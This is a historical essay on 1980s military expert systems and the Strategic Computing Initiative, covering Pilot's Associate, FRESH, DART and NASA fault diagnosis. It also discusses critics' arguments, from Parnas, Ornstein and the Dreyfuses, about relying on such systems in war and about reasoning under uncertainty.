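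According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper, the two leading figures in the Strategic Computing Initiative, disagreed about how to organize it. Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop a broad base of technology and let uses emerge. Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for weapons and capabilities that it could picture and that had delivery dates. He asked Clinton Kelly, who had published the 1973 Bayesian model of chains of evidence with Scott Barclay, to help define the applications, which were an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a set of aids for battle management.

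The applications set targets for the research. For example, the plan called for real-time understanding of speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place, because fleet staffs and pilots would need it. But the application managers had no authority over the managers who funded speech recognition and faster computers, so they had to plan around components that might not be delivered.

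Developers' public claims went further than their published results. Bonissone told the Los Angeles Times that General Electric's battle simulation could consider "almost everything that will have a bearing in a battle". The naval test of RUM that General Electric published two years later involved only two vessels.

By the late 1980s Strategic Computing was clearly not going to reach its larger goals, and insiders blamed poor integration, organization and communication. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987, made deep cuts to artificial intelligence funding. He thought DARPA should back only the most promising technologies, and he did not expect artificial intelligence to be the next major advance.

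DARPA commissioned an outside history of the programme, which might have supplied an official verdict. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a new office director, Howard Frank, ended the sponsorship because he thought a favorable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman finished the book without DARPA's money or full access to its records. They found that even the programme's veterans disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements.

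### Pilot's Associate

Pilot's Associate was meant to act as a second crew member in a single-seat fighter. Early studies divided it into five cooperating expert systems, which Banks and Lizza (1991) describe in *Pilot's Associate*. One assessor monitored the aircraft's own systems and another monitored the outside world. Two planners handled the mission and the tactics, and the fifth system was the interface to the pilot.

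The Air Force's laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base ran most of the work. In 1986 DARPA awarded $8.8 million to a team under McDonnell Aircraft to work on attacking ground targets and $13.2 million to a larger team under Lockheed to work on air combat. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they expected an advantage in bidding for the Air Force's next fighter. Boeing had also built prototypes. *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes four, including a situation assessor and a mission planner. Boeing ran all four both separately and with a flight simulator.

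Uncertain evidence mattered most in situation assessment, because sensor reports on another aircraft are incomplete and its pilot is trying to conceal what the aircraft is and what it will do. General Electric's RUM did part of the situation assessment in Lockheed's system.

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit, where it identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned when the mission changed, advised on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to do work that a real flight would have required in 30. The Air Force did not regard this as a failure, because much of the software was running on slower machines than were available and the planners had counted on DARPA's research to deliver much faster computers in the next few years. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning with less perfect sensor data and used faster programming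 languages and machines.

The Good Science Project account describes the two demonstrations by the tasks the system performed and the time it took. Those measures do not show how often the system correctly identified other aircraft. A simulator is well suited to measuring this because the engineers know the true identity of every aircraft in it.

After the first demonstration, the Air Force hoped to have a version flying within three years. By about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen, and the project never reached a working aircraft. Lockheed's engineers learned a good deal about making several expert systems work together, and later systems used parts of the technology.

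### The fleet and the Army

The Navy's battle-management work produced FRESH, the Force Requirements Expert System, which entered service and helped the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii decide which ships to assign to which tasks. Development began in 1985, with Texas Instruments as a contractor, and cost about $10 million, less than half of what DARPA awarded for Pilot's Associate. The reported benefits after two years of use were faster and more accurate decisions.

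That claim is more persuasive for a system in daily use than for a demonstration, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the rules and how much from having the fleet's information in one place. FRESH was part of the command center's existing computer system, so its users did not have to type in the state of the fleet, whereas the Marines had to type in BATTLE's targets.

The main difficulty in such a task is the number of possible assignments. A fleet staff knows the identity and rough location of its own ships, and their crews do not try to mislead it. The staff may be unsure how long a repair will take, for example, but an officer can telephone the ship and ask.

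FRESH was harder to transfer to another site than to use. The Atlantic Fleet needed changes to the system's inputs and outputs, which a Navy thesis identified, although the two fleets' headquarters did much the same job. DARPA also chose FRESH as a testbed for speech recognition. Because the fleet's data were secret, the Naval Ocean Systems Center had to build an unclassified imitation for researchers. A study found that a voice interface would need a vocabulary of more than 600 words.

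Army officers had the harder problem of estimating what an enemy was doing. The AirLand Battle Management project was named after the Army's doctrine of fighting the enemy's front and rear forces at the same time. The clearest published account of how a Strategic Computing system weighed evidence for Army surveillance is of ADRIES, the radar-image system. Levitt's team gave no error rate for it.

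The Army's Artificial Intelligence Center worked mostly on administrative problems. FCW, a trade publication about government computing, listed its projects in June 1988. One program drew organization charts from staffing files, another kept track of units and their equipment, and a third matched soldiers to understaffed jobs. Only one, which recommended disability percentages for patients, weighed evidence about an individual case. The center had checked this program on 20 psychiatric case histories and was checking it on more than 200 others. The director reported that disability awards had become more consistent, though that does not show they had become more accurate.

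### Spacecraft and launch equipment

By 1981, Leonard Friedman at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was working on plausible inference for tracing faults in spacecraft. Several groups took up similar problems during the decade. *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems* (Marsh, 1986) has 24 entries on space, covering satellite control, orbits, Space Shuttle navigation, fuel cells and the loading of rocket fuel, for which MITRE and NASA each had an entry.

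Diagnosing a machine differs from identifying a ship because engineers have the machine's drawings and nobody is trying to deceive them. The main uncertainty is whether a strange reading comes from the equipment or from the sensor. Suppose a fuel line leaks in one launch in 1,000, a leak always produces a low pressure reading, and a sensor falsely reads low in one launch in 100. After one low reading, the probability of a leak is only 9 percent. If a second sensor of the same kind, which fails independently, also reads low, the probability rises to 91 percent. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by installing another sensor, but a patrol trying to identify a foreign ship does not have that option.

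NASA's evaluations in Marsh's guide mostly cover the tools for building expert systems. The agency timed several of the commercial packages, and its Johnson Space Center used three of them and asked for changes to all three. These reviews helped engineers choose software, but they did not measure how often a finished system found the right fault.

### How many systems left the laboratory

Most of the expert systems that the industry publicized in the mid-1980s were prototypes. In a review for the Air Force, *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, Martin (1986) sorted the 179 systems in a 1985 catalog by stage of development.

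| Stage | Share of the 179 systems |
|---|---|
| Research prototype | 52.2% |
| Demonstration prototype | 29.8% |
| Field prototype | 6.8% |
| Production prototype | 2.3% |
| Commercial system | 5.0% |
| Other | 3.9% |

About four systems in five had not gone beyond research or demonstration. Military systems were the second-largest group, after medical ones. These figures are rough because the catalog was incomplete and would have missed secret systems. Many entries were also only a few years old in 1985, and FRESH, begun that year, did reach users. But the shares fit what people in the business were saying. Marsh reports that instructors at a military course thought most expert systems existed "only in prototype". An Army general complained late in 1985 that artificial intelligence "hasn't done anything for us yet". The instructors' view carries weight because they supported the technology,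 and Marsh's publisher sold newsletters to companies hoping to profit from it.

Intelligence agencies appeared to be closer to regular use. According to Marsh, the National Security Agency was distributing an analysis system to its own staff, and the CIA had equipped a room with 12 workstations to study possible uses. The California company Advanced Decision Systems had delivered a prototype that helped junior analysts decide whether a radar signal came from a known Soviet system and, if not, how it differed. The same company's program for managing a fighter's electronic warfare equipment ran only in simulation. This difference is not surprising, because an analyst has time to wait for an answer and check it, unlike a pilot under attack.

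The survey *Expert system technology for the military* also suggests that uncertainty methods were a secondary concern for builders. It is mostly about applications, and certainty factors, Dempster-Shafer theory and fuzzy sets appear in its second appendix. Its abstract refers to "Bayesian certainty factors", although Shortliffe and Buchanan had proposed certainty factors as an alternative to Bayesian probability.

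### DART

The greatest success that DARPA's supporters claim for this period is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped military planners schedule the movement of troops and supplies. A military exercise in November 1989 had exposed serious bottlenecks in the existing planning systems. BBN, the ISX Corporation and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory proposed DART in November 1990, built a prototype in eight weeks, and delivered it to the US Transportation Command at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Planners used it to revise the movement of forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia.

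A widely repeated estimate is that by 1995 DART had saved as much as DARPA had spent on artificial intelligence in the previous 30 years. The figure is uncertain, because accounts of the savings during the war itself range from millions of dollars to billions, and any estimate depends on a guess at what the movement would have cost with the old methods. But the planners clearly wanted the program, and they used it on a real operation at short notice.

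Computers were much better suited to scheduling than to identifying an enemy. Suppose a plan calls for moving 10,000 tons by air, with 20 flights a day carrying 25 tons each. The flights alone would take 20 days, but if the receiving airfield can unload only 300 tons a day, the move will take 34. A program can find this delay immediately by comparing the two limits. A planner can check that result by hand, whereas an officer has no comparable way to check a program's identification of a radar contact.

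### Speed, integration and upkeep

Builders who explained their difficulties seldom blamed the uncertainty calculus. In 1989 Bonissone, who had spent years on the theory of uncertainty, sorted the risks of building a real-time system into three groups. The calculus appeared in only one group, as one of five requirements. The other four required the program to use default assumptions, withdraw them when better evidence arrived, update its conclusions without repeating work, and keep track of the time left.

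Bonissone's second group of risks came from building quick prototypes, which could lead a careless designer to assume that the design for a toy problem would also work at full size. The third group consisted of ordinary software problems, such as testing the rules, meeting response times and moving the program to other computers. RUM and its faster successor ran in Lisp, the usual language of artificial intelligence research, on Sun and Symbolics workstations. General Electric was rewriting part of the software to produce code in C or in Ada, the Pentagon's standard language, so that applications could run on other machines. Engineers would still have to translate some of each application by hand.

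Contractors who had tried to build fast systems described the same trouble. Robert McArthur of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little said that "real-time" expert systems were "real hard" to develop. His firm had worked on a dozen or more expert systems and had never found a commercial tool that was sufficient on its own to build one. Two other engineers, Michael Crone and David Hall, concluded that expert systems could not yet direct battlefield operations in real time. They proposed that the government buy the systems in two stages and stop if the first did not prove the concept.

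Mike McCown of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center complained that a system could not handle a new input, however similar to an old one, until somebody added it explicitly. Experts and engineers therefore had to keep updating the rules, which took up the time of the specialists whose scarcity had justified the system. According to Marsh, new researchers with doctorates earned $75,000 to $85,000 a year, and support for a single Symbolics computer could cost $20,000 to $30,000 a year.

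The choice of uncertainty calculus did affect speed and maintenance. Restrictions on its rules made RUM faster, and the Navy's ship classifier became easier to maintain when Pearl and Kim's method replaced PROSPECTOR's. An engineer could reasonably have chosen a calculus for these reasons without caring about the debate over the foundations of probability.

The calculus may have mattered more than the builders' complaints suggest. FRESH and DART reached their users, and both dealt mainly with the sponsor's own ships, aircraft and cargo. SIAP, Pilot's Associate, ADRIES and the ship classifier had to interpret doubtful evidence about someone else's forces. Of these, only SIAP and the ship classifier have published scores, both from prototype trials. If a program is six times too slow or receives damaged data, those problems appear before any caused by its probabilities. The effects of a poor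 calculus would have appeared later, after officers had used the program long enough to compare its confident identifications with what the contacts turned out to be.

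## Criticisms of relying on expert systems in war

Some critics argued that an expert system would be unsafe to rely on in war even if its builders solved the problems of speed, data and upkeep. Several of these critics had worked on military projects, as had some of the colleagues who answered them.

### Possibilities missing from the list

Every competing method for reasoning under uncertainty can weigh only the possibilities that a system's builders listed, and war produces others. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman raised the general problem in an assessment of the Strategic Computing program, which they wrote for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and which *Computers and People* reprinted in 1985. They wrote that any computer system can respond appropriately to only a limited range of situations, and that unanticipated events are liable to set off abnormal reactions.

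Ornstein and colleagues drew their evidence from the systems that warn the United States of a missile attack. Engineers had deliberately made these systems oversensitive, and they regularly gave false alarms. The causes included a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip that put stray numbers into a message about incoming missiles, and an operator who mounted a training tape on the wrong drive. Staff handled most alarms routinely, but a few set off the early stages of a full alert. They wrote that the main protection was people with judgment and common sense, who had so far always had time to intervene.

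A program that omits a possible explanation can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose a warning program lists two explanations for a pattern of radar echoes, an attack and random noise in the receiver. An attack has a probability of 1 in 100,000 on any night and always produces the pattern, while noise produces it on one night in 10 million. When the pattern appears, Bayes' rule gives an attack a probability of 99 percent. But if the rising moon also produces the pattern on one night in 1,000, the correct probability is 1 percent.

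An engineer can add "something else" to the list of possible explanations, as Musman and Chang did in their ship classifier, but someone must then estimate how often unforeseen events produce the pattern. If the estimate is one night in a million, the probability of an attack is 90 percent. If it is one night in 10,000, the probability is 9 percent. The entry is still useful because it shows that the answer depends on a rate nobody knows.

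Ornstein and colleagues thought that people cope with surprises through common sense, which draws on a huge background of experience in unpredictable ways. Someone giving a friend directions to a house doesn't mention fallen trees or flat tires, because the friend will know what to do about them. They doubted that anyone could write this knowledge down, since nobody knows in advance which part a situation will require.

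DARPA accepted much of this criticism in its plan for the program. The plan described computers with "inflexible logic" as having limited value in unpredictable battles, and gave that as a reason to build machines that could adapt to what an enemy did. Pentagon officials also told Congress in 1984, according to the reporter Lloyd Schwartz, that people and computers would be "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems". That testimony came before the assessment and addresses it only in part, because DARPA also expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems in a defense against nuclear missiles. At a Senate hearing that spring, Senator Joseph Biden began to ask what would happen if the president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, interrupted to say that "we might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake". Biden replied that he was now convinced he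 did not want Cooper running the program.

DARPA also hoped for at least a thousandfold gain in computing power. War on the Rocks described the programme in 2020 as a pyramid with chips and computer architecture at the bottom and artificial intelligence at the top. Computers have long since achieved that gain, which resolves the builders' complaint that their programs could not keep up with events. Faster computing does not solve the problem with the radar pattern, because a program with the same two explanations would still reach 99 percent, only sooner.

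Programs that learn from past cases have a similar weakness. In the Royal Military College of Canada's *Proceedings 4th Symposium/Workshop on Applications of Expert Systems in DND* (1992), James Bowen of the Ottawa firm CompEngServ proposed a program that would predict an enemy commander's response by finding the most similar earlier battles. He noted that Iraq's defenses in the 1991 Gulf War had resembled those of the First World War. But he accepted that such a system could not learn a principle absent from its cases, such as a new policy of conserving troops.

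Ornstein and colleagues wrote that in some circumstances there might be no way to make reliable decisions, "with computers or with humans". Their argument is therefore strongest against weapons that leave no time to check an alarm. It is weaker against a program like the Navy's ship classifier, whose operator could look at the image again or wait for another.

### Programs that nobody can test

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he had resigned from a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's project for a defense against nuclear missiles, on computing. He did not object to military work in general, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

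His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. Adding a little weight to a bridge bends it a little more, so a few tests show how it will behave at the loads in between. But a program can give the right answer for one input and a disastrous answer for a slightly different one, and there are too many inputs to test them all. If an expert system's rules use 30 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion combinations, and a tester who checked one per second would need 34 years.

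Parnas thought rule-based programs were worse than most programs. He wrote that the rules experts give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that builders add a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones do not handle. This makes the program's behavior hard to predict. Enthusiasts always cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers, but Parnas thought this was an easy problem and had read that the program had become a "maintenance nightmare".

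Parnas also doubted that any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, which would leave a missile defense system without the usual source of rules. By contrast, in a talk that Marsh summarizes, Andrew Cromarty of Advanced Decision Systems argued that some difficult problems would require full automation precisely because no human expertise existed.

Programmers had made earlier military software reliable by fixing it while it was in use. Some traveled to Navy ships by helicopter, and others left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defense would have to work in its first battle, which might last half an hour. The New York Times (1985) quoted Parnas as saying, "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it".

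John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought such critics were speaking beyond their competence to help a political cause. In a July letter, McCarthy (1985) pointed out that a government study had estimated that the missile defense would need 6 to 10 million instructions, while AT&T's telephone switching software had 50 million lines and had worked as soon as the company turned it on. He added that engineers could prove parts of a program correct and simulate battles more stressful than a real attack.

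The telephone example shows that size alone does not make software unreliable. But AT&T's engineers had decades of experience with telephone traffic, and no enemy was designing calls to defeat their system. A simulated battle can test software only against the decoys and tactics its designers thought of. Proofs have a similar limit because they show only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong about the enemy. The proofs Parnas had seen were also all for programs well under 500 lines long.

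The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, concluded in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that industry could develop the necessary computers and software within several years. It conceded that nobody could run a full-scale test short of a war, and it expected no breakthrough that would produce ten million lines of error-free code. To simplify the task, it preferred battle groups that could act largely on their own. Contractors had proposed designs that depended on close coordination, but the panel found that in some cases such coordination improved performance by only about 20 percent.

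Engineers could then test a few groups and infer how the whole system would perform, as planners already did with nuclear missiles. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can apply that rate to a larger number of missiles, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

This inference is valid only if failures are independent, just as Dempster's rule requires independent reports. Suppose each of 100 battle groups has an 80 percent chance of working. If the failures are independent, the chance that fewer than 70 groups work is below 1 percent. If instead all the groups run the same program, and the only risk is a 20 percent chance that it contains an error the attack will expose, the expected number of working groups is still 80, but there is a 20 percent chance that none will work.

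The panel recommended diverse designs so that an error in one component would not recur in the others. It also wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms also applied to decentralized designs. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, a news report on the hearing, says that Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories and Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, vigorously disputed his arguments.

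One of the panel's suggestions was that programs carry probabilities along with their data. If sensors report 600 launches, give or take 400, their readings probably conflict, and an officer should doubt the warning. A count of 600, give or take 4, would require close agreement among several independent assessments. Such margins could expose a faulty sensor or module before its error spread, though they would not make the software correct.

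The argument over missile defense software went on for years. Bowyer (2002) describes a debate at MIT in which Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum faced Cohen and Charles Seitz, another member of the panel. In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would cause a missile defense to fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected that finding.

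The two sides were partly judging different systems. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which requires extremely high confidence that it will work. The panel wanted a defense good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure an attack would succeed. A system with a 20 percent chance of total failure would be useless for the first purpose but might serve the second. When a critic raised the question of deterrence, Cohen and Seitz replied in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that proposing national policy was not the panel's job.

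Parnas's argument matters most for expert systems that people cannot test under realistic conditions. MITRE could run SIAP on real ocean data and compare it with two analysts, but nobody could do the same for a program meant to recognize the start of a major war. Fiala, an engineer at Rockwell International, was more hopeful and argued that artificial intelligence was advanced enough for 32 percent of the software in space projects and the missile defense. Fiala based this on a survey of existing and planned applications, which cannot show how a program would behave in its first battle.

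### Whether experts follow rules

Builders of expert systems assumed that experts could state most of what they knew. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, denied this in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They had earlier used Air Force funding to study how pilots acquire skill. They argued that learners pass through five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver shifts gears at a speed the instructor has named, while an expert sees when to shift without consulting a rule. They concluded that experts who have to give rules fall back on those that beginners use, and that a program built from those rules will be competent at best.

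The Dreyfuses cited Air Force instructors who taught student pilots a rule for scanning their instruments. Recordings of the instructors' eye movements showed that they did not follow the rule themselves. In the Dreyfuses' own experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan added numbers he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result suggests that a strong player can choose good moves with little deliberate reasoning, though one player's games are weak evidence about experts in general.

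The psychologist Gary Klein and his group, funded by the Army Research Institute, interviewed experienced fire officers about difficult incidents and analyzed 156 of their decisions. The officers had compared two or more options in fewer than 12 percent of these. In more than 80 percent, they had recognized the situation as a familiar type and taken the action that went with it. Klein later added that a commander will often imagine how the action would unfold, and change it if something seems likely to go wrong. A program that lists options with their probabilities would give such an officer information he seldom uses.

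One of Klein's naval cases closely resembles the problem of the unidentified ship. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, an air defense officer on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* saw a radar contact coming from the coast of Kuwait. It looked much like the American aircraft that had been returning along the same path, but he believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi missile, and the ship shot it down. He was right but could not correctly explain how he knew. Klein's explanation was that the missile flew lower than the aircraft, so it first appeared on radar farther from the coast than they usually did.

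An interviewer could not have obtained this rule from the officer, which supports the Dreyfuses' argument. But once someone has found the rule, a program can use it as ordinary evidence with a likelihood ratio. Dillard's ship program and RUM already had rules about contacts that first appeared on radar at short range. Engineers could discover such a rule from records of earlier contacts, without asking experts how they think.

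Some defense officials were wary for similar reasons. Marsh quotes John Darrah, chief scientist of the Air Force Space Command, who said that warning of a missile attack depended on pattern recognition, which the human brain did best. Darrah wanted to be slow to mechanize it.

The main reply is that a program can match an expert without working the way the expert does, as MYCIN and de Dombal's diagnostic program had shown. Chess later provided another example. In the same issue of Computers and People as the assessment of Strategic Computing, the International Master David Levy predicted that a program would play like a strong grandmaster between 1995 and 2000. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching many millions of positions a second, which no human player can do.

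Expert recognition also has limits. In a joint 2009 article, Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long doubted expert intuition, agreed that it can be trusted only when situations are regular enough to learn from and the expert has had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. Fire officers usually meet these conditions. A naval officer who has met few hostile warships does not, and the same lack of cases makes it hard for an engineer to estimate how such ships behave. The Dreyfuses' argument is therefore a good reason to distrust rules taken from interviews, but a weaker reason to prefer an officer's unaided judgment of rare events.

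### Misplaced trust and false evidence

Even people who built expert systems worried about how others would use them. According to Marsh, Robert McArthur of Arthur D. Little warned that people might expect the systems to think for them, and that operators would then lose their own expertise. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote that the flamboyant names "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had helped raise unrealistic expectations. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, a British critique, observed that such techniques had captured the imagination of military planners.

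Gerald Hopple, a defense analyst, warned in *Decision Aiding Dangers* (1986) about the "law of the hammer", the saying that a child with a hammer finds that everything needs pounding. For example, an analyst with a program for ranking ship types might use it on a contact whose type is already obvious, when the real question is the contact's intentions.

McKean, Fugère and Niem, three mathematicians at the Royal Military College of Canada, were more favorable in 1992, telling the armed forces that the choice was "evolution, or extinction". They surveyed the methods for managing uncertainty from a military point of view, found no single best one, and thought different kinds of problem called for different methods.

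Their main example was a soldier who must decide whether to attack or welcome an unidentified aircraft. In their belief network, the prior probability that the aircraft is hostile is 0.2. A hostile aircraft is more likely to give an improper electronic identification and to fly erratically. Either of these makes radio silence much more likely, and erratic flight makes a loss of altitude somewhat more likely. They calculated that a loss of altitude raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile only to 0.208. If it also gives an improper identification and does not answer the radio, the probability is 0.51 by their numbers.

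McKean and colleagues mentioned that the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had wrongly classified an aircraft as hostile in a fairly similar situation. In July 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending, so in this case the crew would have done better to trust the system.

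A belief network could not have protected the crew from that error if they had typed it in. With the Canadian numbers, replacing the false altitude report with the correct one would lower the probability of hostility from 0.51 to 0.48. If the ship's rule were to fire at any probability above 0.5, the false report alone would cause the attack. A captain should want better evidence before acting on a probability so close to the threshold.

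*Statistical Decision Making with Uncertain and Conflicting Data* (Dillard, 1991), a Navy study, compared four ways of combining reports of doubtful quality, and none was satisfactory for every problem. One test case was the airliner, with invented probabilities and the altitude reported both wrongly and correctly.

Two of the methods allowed a single doubtful report to rule out a possibility completely, which an enemy could exploit. Suppose three equally weighted reports each give a 0.9 probability that a vessel is a warship, and a fourth, caused by a decoy, gives 0. Multiplying the probabilities rules out a warship, while averaging them gives 0.675. But if the fourth report came from a boarding party, a warship should be ruled out, and the average would be badly wrong.

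In Dillard's comparison, Dempster's rule could handle both cases if somebody rated the quality of each report correctly, but it was the only one of the four methods that required independent evidence.

An enemy who learns the program's rules can fake more than one report. In the ship example, a warship that keeps its radar off and stays in the merchant lanes gets a probability of only 0.03. Dillard studied ways to measure conflict among reports so that a program could flag suspicious ones for checking. This should catch a clumsy deception, but the reports on this warship would all agree.

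If engineers assume that half of all warships now hide in this way and the rest behave as before, the same two reports give a probability of 0.17. This is so close to the prior of 0.2 that the officer learns almost nothing from the reports. To learn more, the officer needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as a look at the ship from a helicopter.
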